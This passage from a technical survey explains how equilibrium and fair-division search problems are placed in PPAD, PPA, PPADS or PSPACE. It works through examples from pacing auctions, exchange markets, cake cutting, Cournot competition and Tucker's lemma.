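which is concave in p, since it is a minimum of linear functions. Whenever q is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the best response is exactly p = 1/2. The general proof rewrites each player's max-min problem as a single maximisation, expresses the result as a concave game of polynomial size, and applies the theorem of Papadimitriou and colleagues.

### When players limit each other's choices

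All players in a concave game share the same set S. Suppose one player chooses x and wants it as close to 1 as possible, while another chooses y and wants it as close to 1/2 as possible, subject to the shared constraint x + y ≤ 1. Every point with x + y = 1 and x between 1/2 and 1 is an equilibrium, because neither player can get closer to their target without violating the constraint. If the losses are the squared distances and the penalty is negligible, the combined maximisation finds only (3/4, 1/4). Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, use a game of this kind to show that the combined maximisation can miss equilibria, in this case (1, 0).

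In other games, each player has a separate constraint that depends on what the others do, so there is no single set S over which to maximise. A quasi-variational inequality can describe such games.

An ordinary variational inequality has a fixed convex set Q and a vector-valued function s. A solution is a point z in Q such that s(z) · (z′ − z) ≤ 0 for every z′ in Q. (Most authors use −s and reverse the inequality.) For a game, s(z) contains the partial derivatives of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own variables. The inequality then means that no player can raise their payoff to first order by an allowed change to their own variables, which is enough for a best response when payoffs are concave. In a quasi-variational inequality, the set Q(z) depends on z, and a solution must satisfy z ∈ Q(z) and the inequality for every z′ in Q(z).

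Bernasconi and colleagues describe Q(z) by linear constraints A(z)z′ ≤ b(z), where circuits compute A and b. They require every Q(z) to be nonempty, but this does not guarantee a solution. In a simplified version of their counterexample, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 must choose x = y, and player 2 wants the largest y that satisfies xy ≤ 0. Only (0, 0) satisfies both constraints, but when x = 0, player 2 can choose y = 1 instead, so there is no solution.

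The problem is that player 2's options shrink from the whole interval to {0} as soon as x is positive. Kakutani's theorem allows such jumps in Q, but the best responses within Q may then not have a closed graph. Relaxing the constraint to xy ≤ ν lets player 2 choose any y up to the smaller of ν/x and 1, and this upper limit varies continuously with x. The relaxed problem has a solution at x = y = √ν, so with ν = 0.0001 both players choose 0.01.

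The general problem therefore allows an error ν in the constraints and an error ε in the inequality. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that it is in PPAD, again by reduction to high-dimensional SPERNER. They use a relaxation γ slightly smaller than ν. The relaxed sets have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2L√d/γ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the constraints, because a point allowed at z becomes allowed at a nearby z̃ after a short move towards a point that satisfies the unrelaxed constraints at z̃.

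The reduction colours each vertex v according to the direction from v to z′, the relaxed choice that maximises s(v) · z′ minus a small multiple of |z′ − v|². In a panchromatic simplex, the vertex with colour 0 is close to its z′. That vertex may violate the constraints by slightly more than γ, but by no more than ν, and it solves the inequality with error at most ε.

Taking Q(z) to be the product of the players' allowed sets places the problem of finding approximate equilibria of these games in PPAD. Unlike with the linear-OPT-gate, other players' choices can affect the constraints' coefficients, so every exact solution may be irrational. Kapron and Samieefar independently proved a similar theorem for sets described by separation oracles in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024). Their sets can be more general, but they assume the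 Lipschitz condition that Bernasconi and colleagues derive from the relaxation.

### Correlated equilibria with constraints

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. After hearing it, no player can gain by switching to another action. When players have finite lists of actions and no constraints, solving a linear program gives such a distribution in polynomial time.

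*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023) extends this idea to players with limits on their expected costs. For example, bidders in an auction may have budgets, and what one bidder spends depends on everyone's bids. The distribution must satisfy every player's limits, and no player can be able to gain more than ε by a deviation that stays within their own limits. The definition also specifies which deviations players may consider.

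*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) placed the problem in PPAD by searching for a solution with no correlation. If the players' actions are independent, a player learns nothing about the others from a recommendation, so every deviation simply replaces one mixed strategy with another. It is therefore enough to find mixed strategies from which no player can gain by an allowed deviation. A player's expected cost is linear in that player's own probabilities, with coefficients that depend on the other players' strategies. The problem is then a quasi-variational inequality, and the 2024 theorem applies. The proof assumes that every player always has some deviation that respects the limits, which a costless option to do nothing would ensure.

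Correlation makes the unconstrained problem easy, but Bernasconi and colleagues proved that the constrained problem is PPAD-complete even with correlation allowed, so searching only for independent strategies isn't wasteful. In a simplified version of their argument, two players have opposite payoffs, and player 1's constraints force both players to use each action with the same overall probabilities, h. Their expected payoffs add up to 0 however their actions are correlated. Adding the two conditions that rule out profitable deviations therefore cancels the correlated terms and leaves the condition that h is a best response to itself in player 2's payoff table. Finding such an h is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

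Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium can be PPAD-complete even when no constraints link the players. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves this for polytope games, where each player chooses a point in a polytope instead of an action from a list.

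## How are auction, market and fair-division problems placed in PPAD?

Equilibria also arise in auctions, markets and the division of property, where people need not choose from a finite list of strategies. Placing these problems in PPAD directly requires a simplex of candidate solutions and a colouring of its points. In an advertising auction, for example, a point's colour can be the first buyer to run out of money, so the colours need not come from a function with fixed points.

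### Pacing equilibria

Advertisers on large platforms take part in thousands of auctions a day with limited budgets. If they bid the full value of every slot, they might run out of money before the best slots come up. Platforms such as Facebook therefore scale down all of an advertiser's bids by the same factor, called a pacing multiplier.

In the model that Chen and colleagues study, n buyers bid for m goods. Buyer i has a budget Bᵢ, values good j at vᵢⱼ, and bids αᵢvᵢⱼ, where the multiplier αᵢ is between 0 and 1. Each good has its own second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Buyers who tie for the highest bid may share the good, and a share is a probability of winning. A pacing equilibrium consists of multipliers and shares that meet four conditions:

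- Only the highest bidders for a good receive a share of it.
- The shares of any good with a positive bid add up to 1.
- No buyer spends more than their budget.
- Any buyer who spends less than their budget has a multiplier of 1.

Suppose there is one good. Buyer 1 values it at 1 and has a budget of 1, while buyer 2 values it at 4 and has a budget of 1/4. Buyer 1's multiplier must be 1, because with any lower multiplier they would spend less than their budget. If buyer 2 bids more than 1, they win and pay 1, which they cannot afford. If buyer 2 bids less than 1, they spend nothing, so the last condition requires a multiplier of 1, which would make their bid 4. Buyer 2 must therefore bid exactly 1, with a multiplier of 1/4.

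The outcome then depends on how the buyers share the good. If they split it equally, buyer 2 would pay 1/2, so an auction that always splits ties equally has no equilibrium here. With a share of 1/4, buyer 2 would pay exactly 1/4. The definition therefore makes the shares part of the equilibrium.

### Smoothing the ties

Buyer 2's share jumps from 0 to 1 as their bid passes 1. Neighbouring points of a grid could therefore have completely different outcomes, however fine the grid. Chen and colleagues remove the jump by letting every buyer whose bid is within a fraction δ of the highest bid hⱼ have a share:

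xᵢⱼ = [αᵢvᵢⱼ − (1 − δ)hⱼ]⁺ / Σᵣ [αᵣvᵣⱼ − (1 − δ)hⱼ]⁺,

where [y]⁺ is the larger of y and 0. With δ = 0.1 and buyer 1 bidding 1, buyer 2's share is 0 up to a bid of 0.9. It then rises continuously to 1/2 at a bid of 1, and to the whole good at a bid of 10/9. At a bid of about 0.936, buyer 2 gets a share of about 0.267 and spends exactly 1/4.

The last condition also becomes approximate. A buyer whose multiplier is below 1 − γ must spend at least (1 − γ)Bᵢ. The budgets remain strict limits.

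### Colouring by the first buyer to stop

The simplex contains the points β = (β₁, …, βₙ) whose coordinates are nonnegative and add up to 1. Each point fixes the ratios between the multipliers. The multipliers are αᵢ = tβᵢ, where t increases from 0 until some buyer either reaches a multiplier of 1 or spends their whole budget. The colour of β is the number of the first buyer to do so, with ties going to the lowest number.

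The colouring circuit does not have to simulate this process. Raising t scales all the bids equally, so the shares stay the same and each price pⱼ grows in proportion to t. Buyer i therefore stops at

tᵢ(β) = min{1/βᵢ, Bᵢ / Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(β)pⱼ(β)},

and the circuit looks for the smallest of these n numbers. Some βᵢ is at least 1/n, so the smallest is at most n. A buyer with βᵢ = 0 bids nothing, spends nothing and never stops, so a point on a face with βᵢ = 0 cannot have colour i. This is Sperner's condition.

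With two buyers, the simplex is a line segment. On a grid with spacing 0.01 and with δ = 0.1, the colour changes between these two points:

| β | First to stop | Multipliers | Buyer 2 spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.82, 0.18) | buyer 1 | 1 and 0.220 | 0 |
| (0.81, 0.19) | buyer 2 | 0.963 and 0.226 | 0.25 |

The second point gives an approximate equilibrium with γ = 0.04. The first does not, because buyer 2 spends nothing. On a fine enough grid, every vertex of a panchromatic simplex gives an approximate equilibrium. Each buyer is the first to reach their limit at one of the vertices, where their multiplier is exactly 1 or they spend exactly their budget. Chen and colleagues show that within such a simplex, multipliers and spending have a Lipschitz constant of at most L = (2^|G|/δ)^10,000, where |G| is the number of bits used to describe the auctions. Two vertices differ by at most 2ω in any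 coordinate, where ω is the grid spacing. If 2Lω is at most γ times the smaller of 1 and the lowest budget, every buyer nearly meets the last condition at every vertex. No buyer overspends at any vertex, because t stops rising as soon as one buyer reaches their limit.

The exponent of 10,000 makes the grid very fine, but each coordinate needs only about 10,000(|G| + log₂(1/δ)) digits, plus those needed for γ and the budgets. This number is polynomial in the input size, so finding an approximate pacing equilibrium is in PPAD.

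### From smoothed shares to an exact equilibrium

In the approximate equilibrium, buyer 2 wins a share with a bid of 0.903, although buyer 1 bids 0.963. The next step keeps the shares fixed and adjusts the multipliers until all the buyers who win a share of a good bid the same amount for it.

While some winner i of a good bids less than the highest bidder k, the algorithm raises i's multiplier αᵢ until their bids tie, and then links the two buyers. Whenever it raises one buyer's multiplier, it raises those of all linked buyers by the same factor, which preserves the earlier ties. Each step joins two separate groups, so there are at most n − 1 steps.

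This works only if raising a multiplier never creates a near-tie between two buyers who are already linked. Linked buyers tie on the goods that link them, so the ratio of their bids for any other good is a product of ratios of the given values. Such a product either equals 1 or differs from 1 by at least some minimum amount. Errors can double at each step, so Chen and colleagues choose δ small enough that 2ⁿ times the original error stays below that minimum. This δ has polynomially many digits.

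In the example, raising buyer 2's bid to 0.963 would make them spend 0.266, which is over budget. The algorithm therefore finally scales all the multipliers by (1 − δ)^(2ⁿ), which brings every buyer back within budget. For a small enough δ, this factor is very close to 1.

A linear program then removes the remaining error γ, much as in two-player games. The approximate equilibrium supplies the list of buyers with multipliers near 1, the buyers who pay for each good, and the highest and second-highest bidders. Chen and colleagues use payments as variables instead of shares, because a payment is a share times a price, and both are unknown, so using shares would make the program nonlinear. For the example, the conditions are α₁ = 1, 4α₂ = α₁, payments that add up to the price, and a payment of 1/4 from buyer 2. The solution has α₂ = 1/4 and a payment of 3/4 from buyer 1. Dividing the payments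 by the price of 1 gives the shares.

Finding an exact pacing equilibrium is therefore in PPAD, and a rational equilibrium exists whenever the values and budgets are rational. The earlier existence proof, by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, took a limit and left this unclear.

Smoothing also works beyond second-price auctions. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, randomly change the bids to prove that equilibria exist under a wide range of allocation and payment rules, provided that lowering the other buyers' bids never reduces a buyer's payment. They also draw a contrast with first-price auctions for single items, where the winner pays their own bid. Pacing equilibria in these auctions are also equilibria of a market in which buyers spend fixed budgets, and a convex program finds them efficiently.

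### Market prices

In an exchange market, people sell what they own and use the proceeds to buy what they want. Doubling every price doesn't change what anyone can afford, so we can scale the prices to add up to 1. The possible price vectors p then form a simplex with one corner for each good.

The excess demand Dᵢ(p) is the amount of good i that people want to buy at prices p, minus the amount available. Nobody can spend more than they earn, so the total value of excess demand, p₁D₁(p) + … + pₙDₙ(p), is at most 0. This is Walras's law. The total is exactly 0 if people spend everything they earn. At an equilibrium, no good has positive excess demand.

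For example, one trader owns an apple and spends half of its value on apples and half on bread. Another owns a loaf and spends a quarter of its value on apples and the rest on bread. When both prices are 1/2, the traders together want 3/4 of an apple and 5/4 of a loaf, so the excess demands are −1/4 and 1/4. At prices of 1/3 for apples and 2/3 for bread, they want exactly one of each.

The input to Papadimitriou's EXCHANGE EQUILIBRIUM problem is an accuracy ε = 2⁻ᵐ and a machine that computes the excess demand D(p) at prices p to 2m bits. The task is to find prices at which excess demand is within ε of 0, assuming that no good is left over at a price of 0. To show that the problem is in PPAD, Papadimitriou cited the economist Hirofumi Uzawa's proof that the existence of equilibrium prices is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem, so EXCHANGE EQUILIBRIUM reduces to BROUWER.

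A standard function for this reduction looks just like Nash's, with excess demand in place of the gain from a strategy. Let mᵢ = max(0, Dᵢ(p)), and let M be the sum of the mᵢ. The function replaces each price pᵢ with

(pᵢ + mᵢ) / (1 + M),

which raises the relative prices of goods that are in short supply. In the example, it changes the prices from 1/2 each to 0.4 for apples and 0.6 for bread.

At a fixed point, pᵢM = mᵢ for every good. Multiplying by Dᵢ and summing over the goods gives M(p · D) = Σᵢ mᵢ². By Walras's law the left side is at most 0, so every mᵢ is 0 and the prices are an equilibrium.

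The argument also works for approximate fixed points. If no excess demand is larger than K in absolute value and the function moves no price by more than ε′, the squares of the positive excess demands add up to at most nK(1 + nK)ε′, so no good's excess demand exceeds the square root of that bound. As with Nash's function, taking the square root only doubles the number of digits required.

D must also be polynomially continuous on the whole simplex, and the example fails this condition when a price is 0. If apples cost nothing, the owner of the loaf could buy any number of them with a quarter of its value. Capping each person's demand slightly above the total supply removes the problem. The cap creates no false equilibria, because nobody reaches it when demand is at most supply.

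Demand can also jump, as shares do in auctions. Someone who finds two goods equally useful buys only the cheaper one, but finds any mixture equally good when the prices are the same. Papadimitriou's second market problem, COMPETITIVE EQUILIBRIUM, describes each person's preferences separately. He used Kakutani's theorem to place it in PPAD.

Some markets have only irrational equilibria, so placing the problem of finding an exact equilibrium in PPAD requires restrictions on preferences. Vijay Vazirani and Yannakakis proved membership for markets in which a person's satisfaction is a sum of concave, piecewise-linear functions, one for each good. According to Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, this proof started from an approximate equilibrium and needed several technical lemmas to handle abrupt changes in what people buy.

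### Dividing a cake

In envy-free division, people's preferences serve directly as colours, so no function has to be constructed. The problem is to cut a cake into n pieces and give one to each of n people so that nobody prefers someone else's piece. The cake is the interval from 0 to 1, and n − 1 knives cut it at positions x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ₋₁. The set of all possible positions forms a simplex. At each corner of the simplex, one piece is the whole cake. The standard triangulation divides the simplex into smaller simplices.

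Su's version of a method by Forest Simmons assigns each vertex to one of n people so that every small simplex has one vertex for each person. In the standard triangulation, the sum of the knife positions, measured in grid steps, has a remainder when divided by n, and this remainder gives the vertex's owner. Moving from one vertex of a small simplex to the next moves one knife by one step, so the n vertices have n different remainders.

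Each vertex represents a division, and its colour is the number of its owner's favourite piece in that division. If everyone prefers any non-empty piece to an empty one, no vertex on the face where piece i is empty has colour i, so the colouring satisfies Sperner's condition.

Suppose that Alice, Betty and Charlie share a cake. Alice values all parts equally. Betty values the left half three times as much as the right, and Charlie does the opposite. Each values the whole cake at 1. On a grid with steps of 0.1, one panchromatic triangle has these vertices:

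| Knives | Owner | Left | Middle | Right | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | Charlie | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | right |
| 0.2 and 0.7 | Alice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | middle |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | Betty | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | left |

The three people choose different pieces from three slightly different divisions. We can get a single division by using any row and giving each person the piece they chose. Between two vertices of a small simplex, the knives that move all shift in the same direction by one step h. If nobody values any stretch of cake at more than c times its length, each piece gains or loses at most ch in value, so no one envies anyone else by more than 2ch. With h = 0.1 and c = 1.5, the bound is 0.3, but the division in the last row happens to be exactly envy-free.

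Finding a division with exponentially small envy is in PPAD because the search can use an exponentially fine grid and a circuit that computes each owner's choice. Deng, Qi and Saberi proved that this problem is PPAD-complete when a polynomial-time algorithm gives the preferences. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues used the linear-OPT-gate to show that exact versions are also in PPAD, both for cake cutting and for rental harmony, in which housemates divide rooms and rent.

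### Dividing chores

With chores, people prefer an empty piece, so Sperner's condition fails. One way to restore it is to colour each vertex with the number of the piece just before the owner's favourite, counting the last piece as before the first. When several pieces are empty, the owner picks one just after a nonempty piece. The colour is then always the number of a nonempty piece, and in a panchromatic simplex the owners still choose different pieces.

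Indivisible chores need further changes. Sun and Li (2026), in *Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting*, arrange the chores in a row and give each person a consecutive block. An envy-free division does not always exist, for example with two people and one chore. Sun and Li prove that there is always a division in which each person can eliminate their envy of any other person by dropping one chore from an end of their own block. This holds for any number of people, provided that adding chores never makes a block less burdensome. Vittorio Bilò, Martin Loebl and Cosimo Vinci had independently proved the same result.

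The knives move in half-steps and can rest on a chore, which then belongs to neither neighbouring block. Owners choose according to artificial costs that also depend on the chore just to the left of a block. Sun and Li then round a panchromatic simplex to a division of all the chores. The grid spacing is fixed, so the proof needs no limit. If the artificial costs and the rounding can be computed in polynomial time, finding such a division is also in PPAD.

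### Bertrand competition: prices on a grid

Two proofs from November 2026 each reduce a new problem to one that Etessami and Yannakakis had already placed in PPAD, without constructing a triangulation or colouring of their own.

In Bertrand competition, sellers compete on price. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026) study a version on a graph whose vertices are sellers in *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks*. Each seller posts one price between 0 and 1. Some buyers can buy from only one seller. Each other buyer belongs to an edge and buys from the cheaper of the two sellers it connects. Let Mᵢ be the number of buyers whom seller i could serve. In an ε-equilibrium, no seller i can raise their expected revenue by more than εMᵢ by changing price.

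A seller's revenue jumps when their price passes a rival's. The proof handles these jumps by restricting prices to multiples of h = 1/⌈2/ε⌉ instead of smoothing them. The resulting game is finite, and each seller's revenue is a sum of separate payoffs, one for each neighbour and one for the buyers with no other choice. This makes it a polymatrix game, and finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game is in PPAD.

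The equilibrium must also hold when sellers can charge prices that are not on the grid. With ε = 0.1, the grid spacing h is 0.05. Suppose a seller considers charging 0.63. Any rival on the grid who charges more than 0.63 also charges more than 0.60, so the seller would win at least the same buyers at 0.60 and lose at most 0.03 on each. In general, seller i gains at most hMᵢ by leaving the grid, which is no more than εMᵢ/2.

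A computer can check the answer in polynomial time, even though infinitely many prices are possible. Revenue is linear in price between grid points, so the computer has to check only the grid points and the limits just below them.

This proof requires revenues that split into pairwise payoffs, and a rule under which rounding a price down never loses a sale. It also requires a fixed ε, because the finite game has about 2/ε prices for every seller and would be exponentially large if ε were exponentially small.

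### Cournot competition: rounding an approximate fixed point

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and the total supply in each market determines its price. In *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition*, Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi (2026) let each firm supply several markets up to a total capacity. The price in each market is a concave polynomial that never rises with supply, and production costs are convex and quadratic. Each firm's profit is then concave in its own quantities.

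Let gᵢ(q) be firm i's marginal profits, the derivatives of its profit with respect to its own quantities. The function F adds gᵢ(q) to each firm i's quantities and then moves the result to the nearest point within the firm's capacity. The fixed points of F are the equilibria. For example, suppose two firms, each with no costs and a capacity of 1, supply a single market where the price is 1 minus the total supply. Firm 1's marginal profit is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂, so F replaces q₁ with 1 − q₁ − q₂, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The same rule applies to firm 2, and the only fixed point is q₁ = q₂ = 1/3.

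F has a Lipschitz constant with polynomially many digits, so finding an approximate fixed point is in PPAD. The next step is to bound each firm's regret, the most it could gain by changing its own quantities. If F moves firm i's quantities by a distance r, concavity and the geometry of nearest points give

regret ≤ r(2Dᵢ + |gᵢ(q)|),

where Dᵢ is the firm's capacity. When both firms produce 0.33, F moves each quantity by 0.01, and the bound is 0.0201. The actual regret is only 0.000025. Unlike the bound for Nash's function, this one has no square root.

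Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi then round every quantity down to a multiple of a small power of 1/2. Rounding down keeps each firm within its capacity, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much the rounding can increase r. They ask for a fixed point accurate enough to allow for this increase.

Checking the answer means deciding whether any firm can gain more than ε by deviating. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi do this with an algorithm for polynomial inequalities that runs in polynomial time when the number of variables and the degree are fixed. Their membership theorem therefore requires fixed bounds on the number of markets each firm supplies and on the degree of the price polynomials, but not on the number of firms. It also requires concave profits and rational data. The accuracy ε can be exponentially small, because the quantities need only polynomially many digits and the proof never lists the possible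 choices.

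## Where does the argument fail to give membership in PPAD?

The reductions so far all use a rule that gives each path a direction at every node, and they count any end of a path except the known source as a solution. Without that rule, or if only some of those ends count as solutions, a path argument can still prove that a solution exists, but it no longer places the search problem in PPAD.

### Paths without a direction

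PPA is the class of total search problems that reduce to Leaf. An input to Leaf consists of a circuit that lists at most two neighbours for each node of an undirected graph, and a node that has exactly one neighbour. The task is to find another node with exactly one neighbour. PPA contains PPAD, and nobody knows whether the two classes are equal.

The best-known mistake about the two classes concerns Tucker's lemma. Suppose a square is triangulated so that the vertices on its boundary are symmetric about the centre. If each vertex is labelled 1, −1, 2 or −2, and opposite boundary vertices have opposite labels, then some edge joins two vertices with opposite labels. The lemma has a version in every dimension and implies the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, that any continuous map from a sphere to the plane takes the same value at some pair of opposite points.

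Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that the search problem for Tucker's lemma is in PPA. He also claimed it is in PPAD, citing Robert Freund's techniques for directing the paths. In *2-D Tucker is PPA complete* (2019), Aisenberg, Bonet and Buss corrected the claim and explained why the directions fail.

In the plane, the nodes of the path are edges of the triangulation. An edge qualifies if it has the labels 1 and 2 in the upper right quadrant, −1 and 2 in the upper left, −1 and −2 in the lower left, or 1 and −2 in the lower right. Edges on the axes between quadrants follow a similar rule. The path moves from edge to edge through the triangles. When it reaches the boundary, it jumps to the opposite boundary edge, which qualifies because its labels are the negatives of the first edge's. The path ends only at a triangle with two opposite labels.

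Here is a small example, in which a diagonal from bottom left to top right divides each of the four squares.

```
   -1   -2    1
   -2    1    2
   -1    2    1
```

The path starts at the edge from the centre to the right-hand point, with labels 1 and 2. It goes up through a triangle to the edge between the right-hand point and the top right corner, which is on the boundary. From there it jumps to the edge between the left-hand point and the bottom left corner, with labels −2 and −1. The path ends in the triangle formed by that edge and the centre, because the edge between the centre, labelled 1, and the bottom left corner, labelled −1, is a solution.

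There is a consistent rule for directing paths inside the square. In the upper right quadrant, a path keeps 1 on its left and 2 on its right, and in the lower left quadrant, it keeps −1 on its left and −2 on its right. The path in the example leaves the square with 1 on its left, as the rule requires, but re-enters with −2 on its left. Under the rule, both boundary edges are therefore exits from the square, so whichever way we direct the jump between them, one of the two nodes gets two incoming edges. Reversing the rule in the lower left quadrant would not help, because other paths run between the quadrants inside the square.

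Aisenberg and colleagues used this reversal to prove that the problem is PPA-complete. They draw the graph of a Leaf instance on a large grid, where most points have the label 1. Each connection is a wire three points wide, with −1 in the middle, 2 on its left and −2 on its right. Joining two wires head to head would put 2 next to −2 and create a false solution, but an undirected graph sometimes requires such a join. They therefore route one wire across the boundary, which reverses it.

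Tucker's problem is therefore in PPAD only if PPA equals PPAD. The two classes differ when algorithms can look up a node's neighbours but cannot inspect the circuit that computes them. Papadimitriou's claim had also placed two applications of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in PPAD: halving several sets of points with a single hyperplane, and cutting a necklace in a few places and sharing out the pieces so that everyone gets equally many beads of each colour. Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Paul Goldberg proved in *The Complexity of Splitting Necklaces and Bisecting Ham Sandwiches* (2018) that both are PPA-complete. Some other fair division problems, such as envy-free cake cutting, are in PPAD.

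### Sperner colourings on twisted surfaces

The projective plane is the surface made by joining every boundary point of a disc to the opposite point. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues, 2018) restates the planar Tucker lemma as a fact about this surface. If we colour the vertices of any triangulation of it with two colours, one colour contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point. The projective plane is non-orientable, meaning that a traveller can return to the starting point with left and right exchanged.

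Sperner's problem changes in the same way on a non-orientable surface. A Möbius band is a rectangle whose left and right sides are joined after a half twist, so a point at height y on the right side coincides with the point at height −y on the left. Suppose a path heading right crosses this seam with colour 0 above it and colour 1 below. After the crossing, colour 0 is below the path, so it has moved from the path's left to its right. The rule for directing paths in the plane therefore gives the path opposite directions before and after the seam.

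The parity argument still works on the Möbius band. With suitable fixed colours on the boundary, the number of three-coloured triangles is odd, so finding one is in PPA. *Understanding PPA-Completeness* (Deng, Edmonds and colleagues, 2016) proved that this problem is PPA-complete and extended the result to the projective plane and the Klein bottle. Michelangelo Grigni had proved the first result of this kind, for a three-dimensional non-orientable space.

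A surface with no boundary has an even number of three-coloured triangles, so the input has to include one, and the task is to find another. If the surface is orientable, it has equal numbers of triangles coloured 0, 1, 2 and 0, 2, 1 counterclockwise. Friedl, Ivanyos and colleagues constructed particular surfaces on which three versions of the problem are each complete for a different class (*Locally 2-dimensional Sperner Problems Complete for the Polynomial Parity Argument Classes*).

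| Surface | Given triangle | Triangle to find | Complete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientable | colours 0, 2, 1 | any other with three colours | PPAD |
| Orientable | colours 0, 2, 1 | one with colours 0, 1, 2 | PPADS |
| Non-orientable | any with three colours | any other with three colours | PPA |

### Accepting only sinks

PPADS is the class of total search problems that reduce to finding a sink in an End of the Line graph with a known source. PPAD is contained in PPADS, since every sink is a valid answer to End of the Line, but nobody has proved the reverse containment.

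For equilibria of two-player games, the equivalent of asking for a sink is asking for an equilibrium with positive index. Lloyd Shapley defined the index in 1974 for nondegenerate games, in which no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than it has pure strategies in use. At an equilibrium of such a game, both players use the same number of pure strategies, k. Add a constant to each player's payoffs if necessary to make them all positive. Let A and B be the k-by-k tables of the row and column players' payoffs from the strategies in use. The index is then

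(−1)^(k+1) × the sign of det A · det B.

For example, suppose that two players each get 3 if both show heads, 2 if both show tails and 1 if they differ. The game has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | k | det A · det B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show heads | 1 | 3 × 3 | +1 |
| Both show tails | 1 | 2 × 2 | +1 |
| Each shows heads with probability 1/3 | 2 | 5 × 5 | −1 |

Each path of the Lemke–Howson algorithm runs from an end with sign −1 to an end with sign +1, and the artificial start counts as −1. Equilibria of index +1 are therefore the sinks, and those of index −1 are the sources other than the artificial start. Since there are as many sources as sinks, the indices of the equilibria always add up to +1. One orientation of three-coloured triangle outnumbers the other by one for the same reason.

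Game theorists have their own reasons to prefer equilibria with a positive index. An isolated equilibrium has index +1 exactly when we could make it the game's only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies at that equilibrium. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding such an equilibrium in a nondegenerate two-player game is PPADS-complete. Membership in PPADS follows from the directed Lemke–Howson paths. The equilibrium must be exact, because a weak approximation does not generally determine the index.

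Proving hardness required a new construction, because an ordinary reduction from End of the Line to games may turn a sink into an equilibrium of either index. The proof draws the graph on a square and builds a piecewise-linear function with one fixed point for each sink and each source other than the known one. It then converts the function into a complementarity problem and that problem into a game, and shows at each stage that the sign of the relevant determinant is preserved. The result provides a natural PPADS-complete problem whose input contains no circuit or Turing machine, which Constantinos Daskalakis had asked for.

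### The far end of one path

If we also require the sink to be the one on the path that starts at the known source, the problem becomes as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Papadimitriou proves this by treating a computation as a path.

A configuration is a complete record of a machine's memory and position at one moment, and each step leads from one configuration to the next. On an ordinary machine, two different configurations can lead to the same next one. For example, the instruction "set x to 0" leads to the same configuration whether x was 0 or 1. Charles Bennett showed that a reversible machine, on which every configuration has at most one predecessor and one successor, can carry out any polynomial-memory computation using only polynomial memory.

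The configurations of a reversible machine are the nodes of an End of the Line graph. The circuit S carries out one step and P undoes one, and the known source leads to the initial configuration. Following the path from there runs the computation, so the far end is the halted configuration, which contains the answer. In the other direction, polynomial memory is enough to find the far end of any path, because following the path requires storing only the current node.

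This argument carries over to Sperner's problem in three dimensions, because Papadimitriou's hardness proof represents the graph's edges as tubes that never meet, so the same ends stay connected. In the plane, paths sometimes have to cross. Chen and Deng replace each crossing with a switch where the two paths exchange continuations. This preserves the set of ends but changes which ends are connected to each other. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani pointed out this obstacle in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) and left the two-dimensional case open.

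Goldberg settled it in *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* with a construction that has no crossings. He starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ that makes this expression true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. In the colouring, the walk follows wires, which are borders between two colours.

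For each choice of values for the first few variables, the grid has a box with an entrance on the left, another entrance on the right, and two exits on the right marked YES and NO. If the rest of the formula is true for those values, the left entrance leads to YES, and otherwise it leads to NO. The right entrance leads to the remaining exit.

The box for "for every value of x" contains a box for x = 0 and, to its right, a box for x = 1. The first box's YES exit leads to the second box's left entrance, and the second box's YES exit leads to the outer YES exit. If the walk leaves the second box through NO, it has to reach the outer NO exit without crossing another wire, so it goes back into the first box through the right entrance. Inside that box, the left entrance is already connected to the YES exit, so the walk comes out at NO, which leads to the outer NO exit. A similar arrangement handles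 "there is a value of x". In the innermost boxes, every variable has a value, and the colouring circuit evaluates the expression to determine how the wires connect.

The walk from the corner of the grid therefore ends at the outermost YES exit if the formula is true and at the NO exit if it is false. All three colours meet at both exits, so both are valid solutions of the ordinary problem, and finding an arbitrary solution is not enough to decide whether the formula is true.

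Part of the difficulty is checking a proposed solution. An earlier end refutes a false claim that an end is the first in numerical order, but Goldberg notes that there is no efficient way to check whether an end lies on the path from the known source. He also conjectured that, for every path-following algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem, computing the algorithm's output is PSPACE-complete.

### Equilibria with a chosen property

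Economists often want an equilibrium with a particular property, such as the highest total payoff. The path argument gives no control over which equilibrium the path reaches, and requiring such a property typically makes the problem NP-hard.

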